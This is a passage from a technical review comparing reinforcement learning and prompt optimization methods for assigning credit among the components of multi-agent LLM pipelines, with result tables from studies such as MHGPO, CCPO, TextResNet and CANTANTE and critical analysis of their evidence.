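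Another comparison, using smaller pipelines that lacked either a selector or a rewriter and trained the remaining roles jointly, supports this. On HotpotQA, the pipeline without a selector scored 47.9, almost the same as the full pipeline's 48.3, while the one without a rewriter scored 47.1. The final score was used to train the selector in this system, but the trained selector added little that a trained generator couldn't supply.

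In one example, the pipeline had to answer what the Vermont Catamounts soccer team's conference was called from 1988 to 1996. After imitation alone, the rewriter produced one sub-question, about the team's current conference, and the generator gave a wrong answer. After joint training, the rewriter added a second sub-question, "name of the conference from 1988 to 1996". Searching with it retrieved a passage containing the correct name, the North Atlantic Conference, and the selector picked only that passage.

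The new sub-question is poor. It mentions neither Vermont nor soccer, and the search also returned passages about conferences in Oregon and California. It worked because a second, broader search gave the right passage a chance to appear. A judge of sub-questions might well have marked it down, but Chen, Yan and colleagues scored only final answers, so we can't tell from their averages whether sub-questions generally became better, worse or just more numerous.

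### Training without a critic

The critic in MAPPO is another large model that must predict rewards for three very different roles. *End-to-End Optimization of LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Search Systems* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the critic with group averages, as in GRPO. Its method, MHGPO, trains a similar pipeline of a rewriter, a reranker that picks useful passages, and an answerer. One language model, Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, again plays every role, this time without an imitation stage.

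The version of MHGPO called fork-on-first works as follows:

1. The rewriter writes four alternative sets of queries for one question.
2. Each set goes through the rest of the pipeline once, producing four answers with four F1 scores.
3. Each score passes back along its own path, to the reranker's choice and then to the queries. A message that several later outputs used would get the average of their scores.
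4. Each role's format penalties come off its scores.
5. The algorithm compares the four scores within each role and makes the better outputs more probable.

The last step is unusual for the reranker and the answerer, because their four outputs come from different inputs. A good choice by the reranker from useless passages may score below a bad choice from good passages. Chen, Yang and colleagues accept this extra noise. They also tried independent sampling, which compares only outputs for the same input, and a round-robin version, which varies which role produces the alternatives.

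| Training | F1 on HotpotQA |
|---|---|
| None | 21.5 |
| MAPPO | 46.4 |
| MHGPO, independent sampling | 45.6 |
| MHGPO, fork-on-first | 49.4 |
| MHGPO, round-robin | 49.7 |
| MHGPO, fork-on-first with extra final answers | 50.9 |

Chen, Yang and colleagues say independent sampling scores lower because it fails to capture how the roles depend on each other. This is doubtful, because both versions of MHGPO give every role the final score. The comparison group only supplies the baseline, and changing a baseline doesn't normally change the average gradient. The difference more likely comes from noise, the division by the group's standard deviation, or variety in the training data, since fork-on-first gives the reranker and answerer four different inputs per question instead of the one they get under independent sampling.

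The most informative experiment trained some roles and froze others. It used fork-on-first, with averages over three runs.

| Roles trained | F1 on HotpotQA |
|---|---|
| All three | 49.5 |
| Rewriter only | 46.2 |
| Reranker only | 30.8 |
| Answerer only | 29.0 |
| All except the rewriter | 33.7 |
| All except the reranker | 46.8 |
| All except the answerer | 49.0 |

Training the rewriter alone achieved nearly nine tenths of the total improvement, while training only the other two components achieved less than half. This is strong evidence that a final score can train an early component through text, and that later components don't always make up for a bad message. The results fit less well with what Chen, Yang and colleagues conclude, that the improvement comes from training all three roles jointly, since freezing the answerer lowered the score by only half a point.

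The rewriter may account for less of the improvement than it appears to, for two reasons. First, all the roles share one language model, so training the rewriter may also have improved the reranker and answerer, unless the frozen roles ran on a separate copy of the original weights. Second, the untrained pipeline scored slightly below the same model answering without search, which Chen, Yang and colleagues attribute to failures to follow instructions. Some of the rewriter's improvement could therefore come from learning to produce usable queries at all, which MMOA-RAG's rewriter had already learned by imitation.

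They also removed the format penalties, leaving each role with only the final F1 score.

| Method | Reward | F1 | Sub-queries per question | Invalid passage choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fork-on-first | With penalties | 49.5 | 2.0 | 0.05% |
| Fork-on-first | Final score only | 44.0 | 6.4 | 3.8% |
| Round-robin | With penalties | 49.7 | 2.0 | 0.01% |
| Round-robin | Final score only | 45.1 | 6.1 | 2.8% |
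| MAPPO | With penalties | 46.4 | 2.1 | 0.09% |
| MAPPO | Final score only | 35.0 | 10.3 | 5.3% |

Under MHGPO, training on the final score alone more than doubled the untrained pipeline's F1. But the rewriter wrote three times as many sub-queries, and the answers were worse than with penalties. Both the local score and the final result got worse, unlike in the grid, where the local score suffers but the final result improves. A penalty can't raise the pipeline's best possible F1, so it must help by making good behaviour easier to find. When the rewriter sends ten sub-queries, the final score carries little information about which of them helped, while the penalty directly discourages sending so many. A simple local score can therefore help an early component learn to improve the final result.

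The counts give more information about the early component than MMOA-RAG's results do, but they don't measure how well the queries represent the question or how many relevant passages the queries find.

### When a shared reward teaches an early component little

A shared reward can train an early component only if its messages affect the result. In the rewriter example, the gap between 40% and 80% success gives a gradient of −0.10. Suppose the answerer can also see the original question and often knows the answer from memory. It now succeeds 78% of the time after A and 80% after B. The gradient shrinks to −0.005 and is harder to distinguish from noise, so the number of runs needed to estimate it with a standard error half its size rises from 20 to about 6,600.

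Training the rewriter and answerer together can leave the rewriter contributing little. At first the rewriter's messages are poor, so the answerer improves by relying on them less. As the answerer gets better at answering without them, the rewriter's gradient shrinks. Researchers call a component that contributes little but shares the team's reward a free-rider or a lazy agent, though it doesn't need a motive to end up this way.

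When a component's messages don't affect the answer, training doesn't reinforce them on average, so the component mostly drifts. But if training also penalizes long messages, it steadily pushes the component to write less, and the component may end up writing almost nothing.

MMOA-RAG's generator shows that a downstream component can learn to compensate for an earlier one. The experiment doesn't show whether this also slowed the selector's learning, because the researchers didn't measure how good the selections were.

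Freezing the downstream component prevents it from adapting to poor messages. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025), a survey, describes a system called s3 that trains a search component this way. The component gathers documents for a frozen language model, and its score is

gain = (accuracy with its documents) − (accuracy with documents from ordinary search)

If the frozen model would have answered correctly after ordinary search, the search component gets a reward of 0 when the model still answers correctly and −1 when it doesn't. According to the survey, s3 showed that training a searcher for a frozen model can take far less data than training a whole agent to search and answer. Because the gain again measures the final result, it could be higher for documents that suit this particular model than for documents that a human reader would find more relevant.

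### Rewarding the difference a component makes

In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) applied a similar subtraction to a pipeline that solves maths problems, with both components in training. A Thinker writes reasoning, and a Solver reads it and gives the answer. They found that in some pairings the Solver did better alone than with the Thinker, although a shared reward would have given both the same credit.

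Their method, CCPO, also has the Solver answer the problem without the Thinker's message. The Thinker's credit is the team's result minus the Solver's result without that message. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, so there are four cases.

| Team's answer | Solver alone | Shared reward | Thinker's credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 1 | +1 |
| Right | Right | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 |
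| Wrong | Right | 0 | −1 |

The method can't remove the Solver in the same way, because there would be no answer to grade. Instead, the Solver's reward combines the team's result with the result the Solver gets when it works alone.

The Thinker's credit is a removal contribution of the kind Ben-Gal and Tong analysed. So if the solo attempt doesn't depend on the Thinker's current message, the credit can help only by reducing noise. Li and colleagues show that it does reduce noise if the solo result is a better baseline than zero.

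The main experiments use GRPO, which already subtracts the group average, so subtracting a solo result should be compared with that baseline rather than with zero. A solo result is useful mainly because it indicates how hard the problem is, and the group average does this too. Within one problem, the chance success or failure of a solo attempt just adds noise. In the original rewriter example, if the answerer alone succeeds half the time, subtracting the result of one independent solo attempt before centring the rewards raises the variance of the gradient estimate from 0.05 to about 0.11.

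CCPO reshapes the credit before GRPO uses it, which may change the credit's effect. If the reshaping is nonlinear, it may also change the average gradient. An improvement in the experiments could come from better credit for the Thinker, but also from the reshaping, the Solver's new reward, or the extra attempts.

The main results give accuracy in percent with a shared reward and then with CCPO.

| Model | MATH500 | AMC23 | Gaokao2023 | MinervaMath |
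|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.0 → 61.0 | 20.0 → 35.0 | 43.9 → 41.6 | 13.6 → 14.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.8 → 53.4 | 25.0 → 35.0 | 38.7 → 39.5 | 16.5 → 20.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.4 → 77.6 | 57.5 → 45.0 | 57.7 → 59.7 | 24.6 → 26.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 78.0 → 79.4 | 42.5 → 52.5 | 58.7 → 57.4 | 26.8 → 27.9 |

CCPO beat the shared reward in 13 of these 16 comparisons but did worse in both comparisons on a fifth test, AIME25. The gains on MATH500 are 5 to 11 problems out of 500. AMC23 is much smaller, so its large swings in both directions involve only a few problems. Each result comes from a single training run, and CCPO used more computation than the shared reward. With GSPO, a related optimizer, CCPO won four comparisons, lost three and tied three. These results are consistent with a small benefit, but chance could explain much of it.

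Li and colleagues also tested a second method, SEPO, in which the Thinker and Solver rate themselves and each other. These ratings adjust the reward slightly, but it still depends mostly on a separate check of the final answer. SEPO matched or beat the shared reward on most tests with GSPO, again by small margins. The ratings aren't an independent measure of the Thinker's work, because the components that write them also receive the reward.

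To see whether the Solver used the Thinker's reasoning at all, they removed the Thinker after training with CCPO and tested on MATH500.

| Model | Thinker and Solver | Solver alone |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 61.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.4% | 52.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.6% | 76.0% |

The Thinker helped all three models, but for the two larger ones it added only 7 or 8 correct answers out of 500. This test bears more directly on free-riding than final accuracy does, but the researchers didn't also remove the Thinker from the pipelines they trained with a shared reward. If those Thinkers had added less, that would be good evidence that CCPO reduced free-riding. Without that comparison, the test rules out only the extreme case in which the Solver ignores the Thinker completely.

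The Thinker's reasoning was not graded separately. CCPO would reward a Thinker equally for working out the solution correctly and for writing something flawed that happens to lead the Solver to the right answer.

### A trained orchestrator in a commercial product

The research pipelines have two or three trained roles and a fixed order of steps. Some commercial systems are much larger and set the order as they run. Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has a feature called Agent Swarm that divides a task among up to 100 sub-agents and takes up to 1,500 coordinated steps. Moonshot trained it with a method it calls Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning. The next version, K2.6, uses up to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps.

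Zhang (2026) calls this the clearest public example of trained orchestration among the 84 works and systems covered in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, a survey with a cutoff of 4 May 2026. An orchestrator is the component that divides up the work and combines the results. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code also run several agents in parallel, but the public material Zhang examined doesn't show whether either company trains the agents' coordination with reinforcement learning.

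An orchestrator is both upstream and downstream of its sub-agents, because it writes their assignments and later reads what they send back. If training improves the final result, the assignments may have become clearer, or the orchestrator may have become better at combining weak results. In MMOA-RAG, these jobs would belong to the rewriter and the generator, and researchers could leave either one out of the training. The two effects are harder to separate when the same component does both jobs.

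Zhang divides the orchestrator's work into five decisions: when to create a sub-agent, whom to give a task to, how to communicate, how to combine the results, and when to stop. The survey found no method that explicitly uses reinforcement learning to train the decision to stop. Only two of the survey's 84 entries assign a training signal to individual messages, and only one of those estimates what would have happened with a different message.

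Developers can add rewards for the orchestration itself, such as for finishing faster through parallel work or for dividing the task correctly. These would give the orchestrator more frequent feedback, much as the format penalties did for MHGPO's rewriter. But a reward for parallel work might encourage the orchestrator to split tasks that one agent could do better, so it can't replace a measure of the final result.

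Moonshot's figures for sub-agents and steps describe how large the system can get, but they don't measure how much training improved the assignments. Zhang treats the figures as the company's claims, not as independently reproduced results. A direct test would compare the orchestrator's assignments from before and after training, using the same frozen sub-agents to carry them out and the same fixed model to combine the results.

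## Tests of whether prompt optimizers improve the right component

A prompt optimizer can raise a pipeline's final score without identifying the faulty component. Suppose the rewriter often leaves out a crucial name, and the optimizer adds instructions to reason step by step to the answerer's prompt. The answerer may then guess the missing name more often, which raises the score without improving the rewriter. Researchers who train weights can check for this by training one role at a time, as Chen, Yang and colleagues did. Those who study prompt optimizers have sometimes introduced a known fault instead, such as a wrong training answer or a scrambled message, to see how the optimizer responds.

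### Training on wrong answers

An optimizer that learns from mistakes should need correct answers to identify them. In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave a TextGrad-style optimizer wrong answers to its training questions to see how much worse it would do. In each round, the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered three questions, a template paired each reply with the supposedly correct answer, and the model used these pairs to criticize and revise the prompt. Ten rounds covered the 30 training questions once.

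They corrupted the answers in three datasets, each in a different way. For GPQA, a set of expert-level multiple-choice science questions, they marked the next option in the list as correct. For Multistep Arithmetic, which has problems with invented operators, they added a random whole number between −10 and 10 to the true result. For Web of Lies, which has puzzles about which characters are telling the truth, they made up a random answer. Each question kept the same wrong answer throughout, so the optimizer could in principle have learned them.

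In unvalidated training, each new prompt replaces the old one. The researchers ran 30 trials of each unvalidated configuration. In validated training, the optimizer writes three candidates per round and keeps the best one only if it beats the current prompt on 50 validation questions. This uses far more tokens, so they ran only 5 trials of each validated configuration. None of their 12 comparisons between right and wrong training answers showed a significant loss of accuracy.

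The strength of this evidence depends on the number of trials. If wrong answers had a large effect (0.8 standard deviations), an unvalidated comparison would detect it 79% of the time, but a validated one only 12%. The unvalidated trials are therefore good evidence against a large effect, but the validated ones provide almost none. Either kind could have missed a small effect.

Leaving the answers out altogether did hurt performance in the unvalidated trials on Web of Lies, though not on the other two datasets. Even a made-up answer may help there because it usually contradicts "unknown", a reply the model gives too often.

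Melcer and colleagues think the prompts mainly gain instructions about format and general advice, such as to reason before answering or to be concise enough to stay under the length limit. The optimizer can learn these from almost any feedback. Accuracy on GPQA and Multistep Arithmetic rose even when they asked the model to improve the prompt without showing it any training data. Feedback raised accuracy further on Multistep Arithmetic, but most of its benefit seems to remain when it is based on wrong answers.

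A prompt can even improve because of a false diagnosis. In another version of the experiment, a critic judged the replies without seeing the correct answers, and the optimizer used those answers only to improve the critic's prompt. Wrong training answers caused no significant loss here either. In one run on Web of Lies, the model had answered "unknown" for every character. The critic claimed that three characters in one puzzle were all telling the truth, although the puzzle didn't settle whether one of them was lying. The optimizer concluded that such puzzles always have definite answers and put this in the prompt in capital letters. This claim is false, but it raised accuracy because the model is usually wrong when it answers "unknown". Optimizers that saw the correct answers wrote more accurate advice, such as to try several approaches first, but the model often followed it only partly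 and gave up early.

The evidence on validation is mixed. Wang, Alyahya and colleagues lost 22 points when they removed it, but Melcer and colleagues found no significant benefit in their main experiment. Validation did help on Web of Lies with the critic. In a follow-up on that task, choosing among five candidates per round beat unvalidated training, but testing a single candidate before accepting it did not. The benefit apparently came more from having several prompts to choose from than from rejecting bad ones.

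Wrong validation answers lowered accuracy significantly in one of six comparisons. Six independent tests at this threshold would produce at least one significant result by chance about 14% of the time. This result is too weak to establish that selection depends on correct answers more than diagnosis does, though that is plausible.

All of these experiments optimized either a single prompt or a prompt and its critic's prompt. They show that a rising score is poor evidence of a correct diagnosis, but they can't show what happens to feedback as it passes back through a chain of components.

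### Feedback about the wrong component

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TextResNet*, describe three ways in which feedback in a chain can go wrong:

- It becomes so vague on the way back that the faulty upstream component never learns what to fix (signal blockage).
- It tells a downstream component to make up for an upstream error (downstream over-correction).
- It blames a sound upstream component for a downstream error, so the optimizer changes a prompt that was working (upstream pollution).

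They give an example of the first from TextGrad. The question is which truck engine Chevrolet also used in some of its cars. The correct answer is the Big Block, but the pipeline gives a different engine. The feedback tells the answerer to review which engine family suits heavier vehicles. One step back, this becomes advice to distinguish engine families more specifically, and a step before that, advice to improve retrieval of engine types, so the words "Big Block" never reach the search.

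Huang and colleagues tested several optimizers on a five-component pipeline for HotpotQA. A rewriter rephrases the question, an extractor picks search keywords, a search tool fetches Wikipedia passages, a hint writer summarizes the useful parts, and an answerer replies.

| Optimizer | F1 on HotpotQA |
|---|---|
| None | 33.92 |
| TextGrad | 24.86 |
| DSPy (MIPRO) | 44.90 |
| TextResNet, their own method | 46.23 |

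TextGrad made the pipeline 9 points worse, although it also chose its prompts by validation score. DSPy, which doesn't diagnose failures, came within 1.3 points of TextResNet. The researchers had turned off DSPy's worked examples, so it might have done better with its usual settings. On PubMedQA, a set of medical questions, TextResNet led DSPy by only 0.05 points. These results suggest that an optimizer can improve a chain without diagnosing its failures, and that bad diagnosis can do harm.

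TextResNet makes four changes to TextGrad. Components add their outputs to a shared record instead of overwriting earlier ones. A language model splits the feedback on each component into a local part, about the component's own prompt, and an upstream part, about its input. Routing sends only the upstream part to earlier components, and sends nothing if the fault is purely local. A scheduler decides which component to revise next, favouring those that have collected the most local criticism. Huang and colleagues added the changes one at a time.

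| Version | F1 on HotpotQA | Pass rate on BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| TextGrad | 24.86 | 35.71% |
| + shared record | 32.15 | 36.07% |
| + split feedback | 36.69 | 36.50% |
| + routing | 37.71 | 36.70% |
| + scheduling | 46.23 | 37.86% |

Routing, the change most directly aimed at sending feedback to the right place, added about 1 point on HotpotQA. Scheduling added 8.5 points, raising the pipeline's lead over no optimization from 3.8 points to 12.3. This suggests that choosing which component to change matters more than keeping irrelevant criticism away from the others. But the scheduler counts local criticisms, so it needs the split feedback to work, and routing might have added more if the researchers had introduced it last.

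To test the diagnosis, Huang and colleagues shuffled the rewriter's messages between questions before the extractor read them. The extractor received a sensible message about an unrelated question, so every component after it worked from bad input. TextResNet attributed the answerer's errors to its input in 96% of cases.

This test is quite easy, because a message about an entirely different question is much more noticeable than a missing name. It also checks only whether the answerer's feedback places the fault upstream, not whether it identifies the rewriter among the earlier components. A method that always placed the fault upstream would score 100% on the shuffled test, and there was no matching test with a fault planted in the answerer. TextResNet doesn't always place the fault upstream in ordinary training, where its feedback shifted from mostly upstream to mostly local, but those faults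 weren't planted, so the shift can't show that the attributions were correct.

Hand-labelled feedback gives better evidence about realistic errors. Four annotators with PhD-level training classified messages from 50 optimization runs on HotpotQA.

| Feedback | TextGrad | TextResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Too vague to fix the upstream fault | about 35% | about 5% |
| Tells a downstream component to fix an upstream error | about 25% | about 7% |
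| Blames a sound upstream component | about 15% | about 3% |
| Specific and sent to the right component | about 25% | about 85% |

The annotators almost always agreed. But Huang and colleagues designed both the categories and the method that did well on them, and they don't report hiding which optimizer wrote each message. The difference is large enough that some of it is probably real, but an independent group would need to repeat the test to show how much.

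### The same optimizer in different pipelines

*MAS-PromptBench* (Bai and Shi, 2026) kept the optimizer fixed and changed the pipeline. Its main optimizer is a version of GEPA that uses 25 training and 25 validation questions for each system. It keeps the new prompts only if they beat the originals on the validation questions.

Across nine tasks and several frameworks, changes in the final score ranged from +24 to −16 points. Neither extreme is good evidence about feedback in a chain. The +24 came from a chain of agents built with the CrewAI framework and tested on BFCL, which measures whether models call software functions correctly. Optimization raised the chain's score from 60% to 84%, but three of the four other systems already scored 84% or more before optimization. When Bai and Shi built the chain in another framework, LangGraph, optimization lowered its score from 84% to 80%. All the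 BFCL scores are multiples of 4, which suggests that the test had 25 questions, so the 24-point gain would be six questions.

The −16 result was on competition maths, where agents solve each problem independently and then vote. They exchange no messages, so no upstream component could have misled a downstream one. The fall also shows how weak the validation test is. With 25 questions and a success rate of about 70%, the standard error of a measured score is 9 points, so a harmful set of prompts can easily get the highest score.

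In LangGraph, Bai and Shi could vary the arrangement of agents while keeping the rest the same.

| Arrangement | Average change over nine tasks |
|---|---|
| Single agent | +4.2 |
| Independent agents that vote | −0.5 |
| Chain | +0.5 |
| Coordinator with workers | +1.6 |
| All agents exchange messages | +2.3 |

Optimization helped a single agent on seven of the nine tasks. Across the four multi-agent arrangements, it raised the score in 16 of 36 cases, lowered it in 8 and left it unchanged in 12. In the chain, which most resembles the rewriter's pipeline, the change in score ranged from +9 on one tool-calling task to −6.6 on fixing software bugs. These results have no error bars, and many of the differences may be due to chance, but they give little reason to expect an optimizer that works on one prompt to work equally well on a chain.

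Gains also varied by type of task. Across the original mix of frameworks, they averaged 4.3 points for tool calling, 3.7 for coding and 1.3 for reasoning. The order was the same in LangGraph's multi-agent systems, at about +2.3, +1.4 and −0.8. Bai and Shi suggest that prompts more directly control work with a clear format, such as a function call, and that a program can check this work at each step. In a chain of reasoning, later agents may discard an earlier agent's improvement or make its errors worse.

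They also varied the format of messages between agents, from free text to labelled sections to a fixed set of fields. They did this with both GEPA and a version of MIPRO, on HotpotQA and a coding benchmark.

| Message format | GEPA: before → after | MIPRO: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | 21.1 → 22.8 | 21.1 → 21.3 |
| Labelled sections | 18.6 → 21.0 | 18.6 → 23.4 |
| Fixed fields | 17.9 → 22.1 | 17.9 → 24.1 |

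Prompt optimization improved structured systems more than free text, and Bai and Shi conclude that more structure gives optimization more room to improve a system. The gains were larger partly because the structured systems started lower. Free text still had the highest score after optimization with GEPA, and the structured formats finished ahead only with MIPRO. Developers choosing a format care about the final score, so the better choice depends on the optimizer.

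On the same two benchmarks, larger teams gained less, with the average change falling from +2.4 points with two agents to +0.6 with four, −0.9 with eight and −2.1 with ten. Much of this decline comes from one configuration, the coordinator with workers on HotpotQA, which went from +5 with two agents to −12 with ten. Without it, the averages would be about +2.0, +2.0, +0.3 and −0.7, a smaller decline that starts only after four agents.

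### Credit for each component

An optimizer that changes several prompts at once can also misjudge the effect of each one. In the earlier example, the rewriter's prompt 1 leads to 60% success and prompt 2 to 76%. Suppose the optimizer tries prompt 1 with the original answerer prompt, and prompt 2 with a new answerer prompt that halves the success rate. The pipeline then succeeds 60% of the time with prompt 1 and 38% with prompt 2, so an optimizer that passes the final score to both components will prefer the worse rewriter prompt.

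*CANTANTE* (Zehle, 2026) uses a language model to separate such effects. The optimizer proposes several prompts for every agent, combines them into different versions of the whole system, and runs each version on the same question. The model then compares the outputs and final scores of three versions at a time and gives every agent a credit between −1 and +1. The optimizer compares each agent's prompts by their average credit. In the example, the model might attribute the failure on a good query to the answerer alone. Like any critic, though, it might also attribute the failure to the query's broken grammar.

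Zehle compared CANTANTE with GEPA and MIPROv2, a newer version of MIPRO, over three runs each.

| Optimizer | Programming (MBPP) | Maths (GSM8K) | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5% | 59.2% | 9.7% |
| GEPA | 23.0% | 61.3% | 10.9% |
| MIPROv2 | 18.4% | 69.8% | 14.2% |
| CANTANTE | 41.9% | 82.3% | 11.9% |

The programming tasks are short, so a starting score of 5.5% suggests a basic fault, perhaps in how the agents passed on their work. Some of the gain may come from fixing that fault. On HotpotQA, the differences between optimizers are small compared with the variation between runs.

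To isolate the effect of the credits, Zehle replaced them with the plain final score on GSM8K. With the same number of steps, accuracy fell from 84.0% to 70.6%. But assigning credit uses tokens, and when the simpler method used those tokens for more steps, it reached 79.6%. With the same token budget, then, credit for each agent added 4.4 points. That is about the standard deviation between CANTANTE's own runs, and Zehle tested it on only one random seed. Even without the credits, the system scored almost 10 points above MIPROv2's average, so much of CANTANTE's lead seems to come from its underlying prompt optimizer.

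Assigning credit badly can be much worse than not assigning it at all. When the model compared only two versions of the system at a time, accuracy fell to 29.6%, far below both the result from using the final score alone and the average for the original prompts. Zehle found that the credits still pointed in roughly the right direction on average but varied too much from question to question. When two versions differ in every prompt, it is hard to tell which difference mattered.

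Zehle also measured how closely each agent's credits tracked the final score. In the programming system, the validator's credits tracked it best and the planner's and coder's only weakly, which shows that the model assigning credit wasn't just copying the score to every agent. In the maths system, three agents had the same task, but the third's credits tracked the score much more closely than the first's. Zehle attributes this to the agent that combines their answers, which may give more weight to the last one it reads. The model that assigns credit could have the same bias, and the correlations are consistent with both explanations. Changing one agent's prompt while keeping the others fixed would show that agent's actual effect on the score, which could be used to check the credits.

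### Edits that break the interface

Even when an optimizer revises the right component, the revision can remove something that other parts of the pipeline rely on. Bai and Shi print the prompts of a coordinator that fixes software bugs with three workers. The original prompt lists three tools for delegating to them. The optimized prompt omits these tools and adds two others, for writing files and running commands, although Bai and Shi say that optimization didn't change the available tools. If so, the coordinator's instructions no longer match the system. The score still rose from 30% to 33.3%, which would be one more bug fixed if the test had 30 bugs, as the scores suggest.

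*Control-Data Flow Separation* (Zhang, Murtaza and colleagues, 2026) studied systems in which such a mismatch stops the program. One system reviews scientific papers. Its leader sends sections of a paper to three workers and combines their comments. The leader has to name the next worker in an exact format because ordinary program code reads the name and passes on the message. The instructions for this format are in the leader's prompt, so an optimizer can rewrite them while trying to improve the reviews.

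After TextGrad optimized the review system's prompts, no run finished properly, and the score for overlap with human reviewers' comments fell from 31.0% to zero. That zero doesn't show whether the leader's judgement improved, because the program couldn't read the leader's decisions. In a life-insurance pipeline that passes a medical summary through three agents, only 56.7% of runs finished properly after optimization, although accuracy changed little, from 20.0% to 18.3%. In a simpler insurance pipeline, every run finished and TextGrad raised accuracy from 36.7% to 47.8%.

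Zhang and colleagues therefore split each agent's output into control fields, which the program reads, and free text, which the other agents read. The optimizer can't edit the instructions for the control fields. If an agent fills them in wrongly, the program prompts it again or uses a default. Every run then finished, and the scores rose to 44.4% for reviews and 36.7% for the harder insurance task.

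The separation prevents the breakdown, but less of the gain comes from optimization than these figures suggest. An unoptimized DSPy version of the review system already scored 41.8% and finished every run. On the harder insurance task, a prompt written by the researchers' industry partner scored 31.7%. The difference from 36.7% averages one of the 20 test cases per run. Fixed control fields also ensure only that a decision has the right form. The leader can still send a section to the wrong worker or leave out the most important comment, and the program will continue without detecting the mistake.

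## Weight training, prompt optimization and local rewards compared on the same pipelines

Results from different papers can't be used to rank these approaches, because the pipelines, models and tests also differ. Three studies avoid much of this problem by optimizing the same pipeline in different ways. *Composing Policy Gradients and Prompt Optimization for Language Model Programs* (Ziems, Soylu and colleagues, 2025) compares GRPO, the MIPRO prompt optimizer, and MIPRO followed by GRPO. Agrawal and colleagues compare GEPA with GRPO and MIPRO. *OPTIMAS* (Wu, Sarthi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that learns a separate reward for each component. The components in all these pipelines pass text to each other, so none of the studies includes backpropagation between components.

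The table covers the pipelines with more than one component. The first four rows come from Ziems and colleagues, the next four from Agrawal and colleagues, and the last five from Wu, Sarthi and colleagues. Each row has its own scoring rule, so scores are comparable only within a row. A run is one execution of the whole pipeline.

| Pipeline | Models | Start | MIPRO | Policy gradient | Other method | Runs used |
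|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAPILLON | Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2 | 83.9 | 83.9 | MIPRO, then GRPO: 86.5 | GRPO 36,000 |
| PAPILLON | Qwen3 8B | 78.3 | 78.1 | 83.3 | MIPRO, then GRPO: 81.1 | GRPO 36,000 |
| HoVer, four searches | Llama 3.1 8B | 59.5 | 63.4 | 60.2 | MIPRO, then GRPO: 68.3 | GRPO 36,000 |
| HoVer, four searches | Qwen3 8B | 60.6 | 69.3 | 71.0 | MIPRO, then GRPO: 71.5 | GRPO 36,000 |
| HotpotQA | Qwen3 8B | 42.3 | 55.3 | 43.3 | GEPA: 62.3 | GRPO 24,000; GEPA 6,871 |
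| IFBench | Qwen3 8B | 36.9 | 36.2 | 35.9 | GEPA: 38.6 | GRPO 24,000; GEPA 3,593 |
| HoVer, three searches | Qwen3 8B | 35.3 | 47.3 | 38.7 | GEPA: 52.3 | GRPO 24,000; GEPA 7,051 |
| PAPILLON | Qwen3 8B | 80.8 | 81.6 | 86.7 | GEPA: 91.9 | GRPO 24,000; GEPA 2,426 |
| Amazon | Qwen 2.5 1.5B, GPT-4o-mini | 21.2 | 18.2 | 21.9 | Optimas: 24.2 | MIPRO 240; Optimas 310 |
| PubMedQA | Several | 57.5 | 60.3 | – | Optimas: 69.1 | MIPRO 660; Optimas 520 |
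| STaRK-Prime | Claude 3 Haiku | 40.7 | 41.4 | – | Optimas: 50.5 | MIPRO 660; Optimas 510 |
| HotpotQA | GPT-4o-mini | 33.8 | 44.9 | – | Optimas: 50.5 | MIPRO 2,090; Optimas 2,020 |
| BigCodeBench | Claude 3 Haiku | 36.7 | 33.8 | – | Optimas: 38.9 | MIPRO 280; Optimas 210 |

### One reward for every call

GRPO compares several outputs a model wrote for the same prompt. In a pipeline, usually only the first call has the same prompt in every run, because later prompts contain the outputs of earlier calls. Ziems and colleagues therefore give every call the final reward of its run and group the calls in one of two ways.

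Their main method groups calls by module, their word for a component. The HoVer pipeline, for example, collects the Wikipedia passages needed to check a claim. It first searches for the claim itself. A note writer then records what the results establish, and a query writer proposes new searches. Each makes three calls per run, so twelve runs on one claim give six groups of twelve calls, with the query writer's first calls in one group, its second calls in another, and so on. If a run finds 80% of the right passages, all six of its calls get a reward of 0.8. Within each group, the update makes the calls from better runs more likely, even though the calls may have had quite different inputs.

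The alternative is to group by whole run, which gives every token in a run the same credit. If all runs make the same calls, this differs from grouping by module mainly in how it weights calls of different lengths. Suppose a run contains a 50-token query and a 450-token note. Grouping by module gives the two calls equal weight, so each query token counts nine times as much as each note token. Grouping by whole run gives the query a tenth of the total weight.

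Runs can also make different numbers of calls, for instance when one stops early because the program can't read an output. Suppose eleven runs call the query writer three times and the twelfth calls it once. Developers who group calls by module can truncate, keeping only the groups that every run reaches, but the one failed run then removes the second and third queries of the other eleven from training. Ziems and colleagues filled the gaps by copying calls at random from the short run. Its only query then appears in all three groups, and in two of them it is compared with queries from a later stage. Grouping by whole run requires neither truncating nor filling gaps.

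Ziems and colleagues tried whole-run grouping only with Qwen3 8B on HoVer, where it scored 75.3, compared with 71.0 for grouping by module. They also changed the loss function and tuned the group and batch sizes, so the grouping may explain little of the gain. The 75.3 is also higher than the 71.5 from MIPRO followed by GRPO, which suggests that the ranking of the methods depends on how well developers tune the reinforcement learning.

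### How much the combination adds

Ziems and colleagues report that MIPRO followed by GRPO improves accuracy by an average of 11% over the untrained pipeline and 5% over MIPRO alone. These are relative gains; the average score rose 7.1 points, from 66.3 to 73.4, and was 3.4 points higher than with MIPRO alone. Banking77, a single-component classifier of bank customers' questions, makes up a third of each average. The conclusion is much the same without it, with averages of about 68.7 for the untrained pipelines, 73.7 for MIPRO, 74.6 for GRPO and 76.9 for the combination.

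The combination scored highest in three of the four multi-component rows. The exception was PAPILLON with Qwen3 8B, where GRPO alone scored 2.2 points higher, though the combination's results varied by about 4 points between runs.

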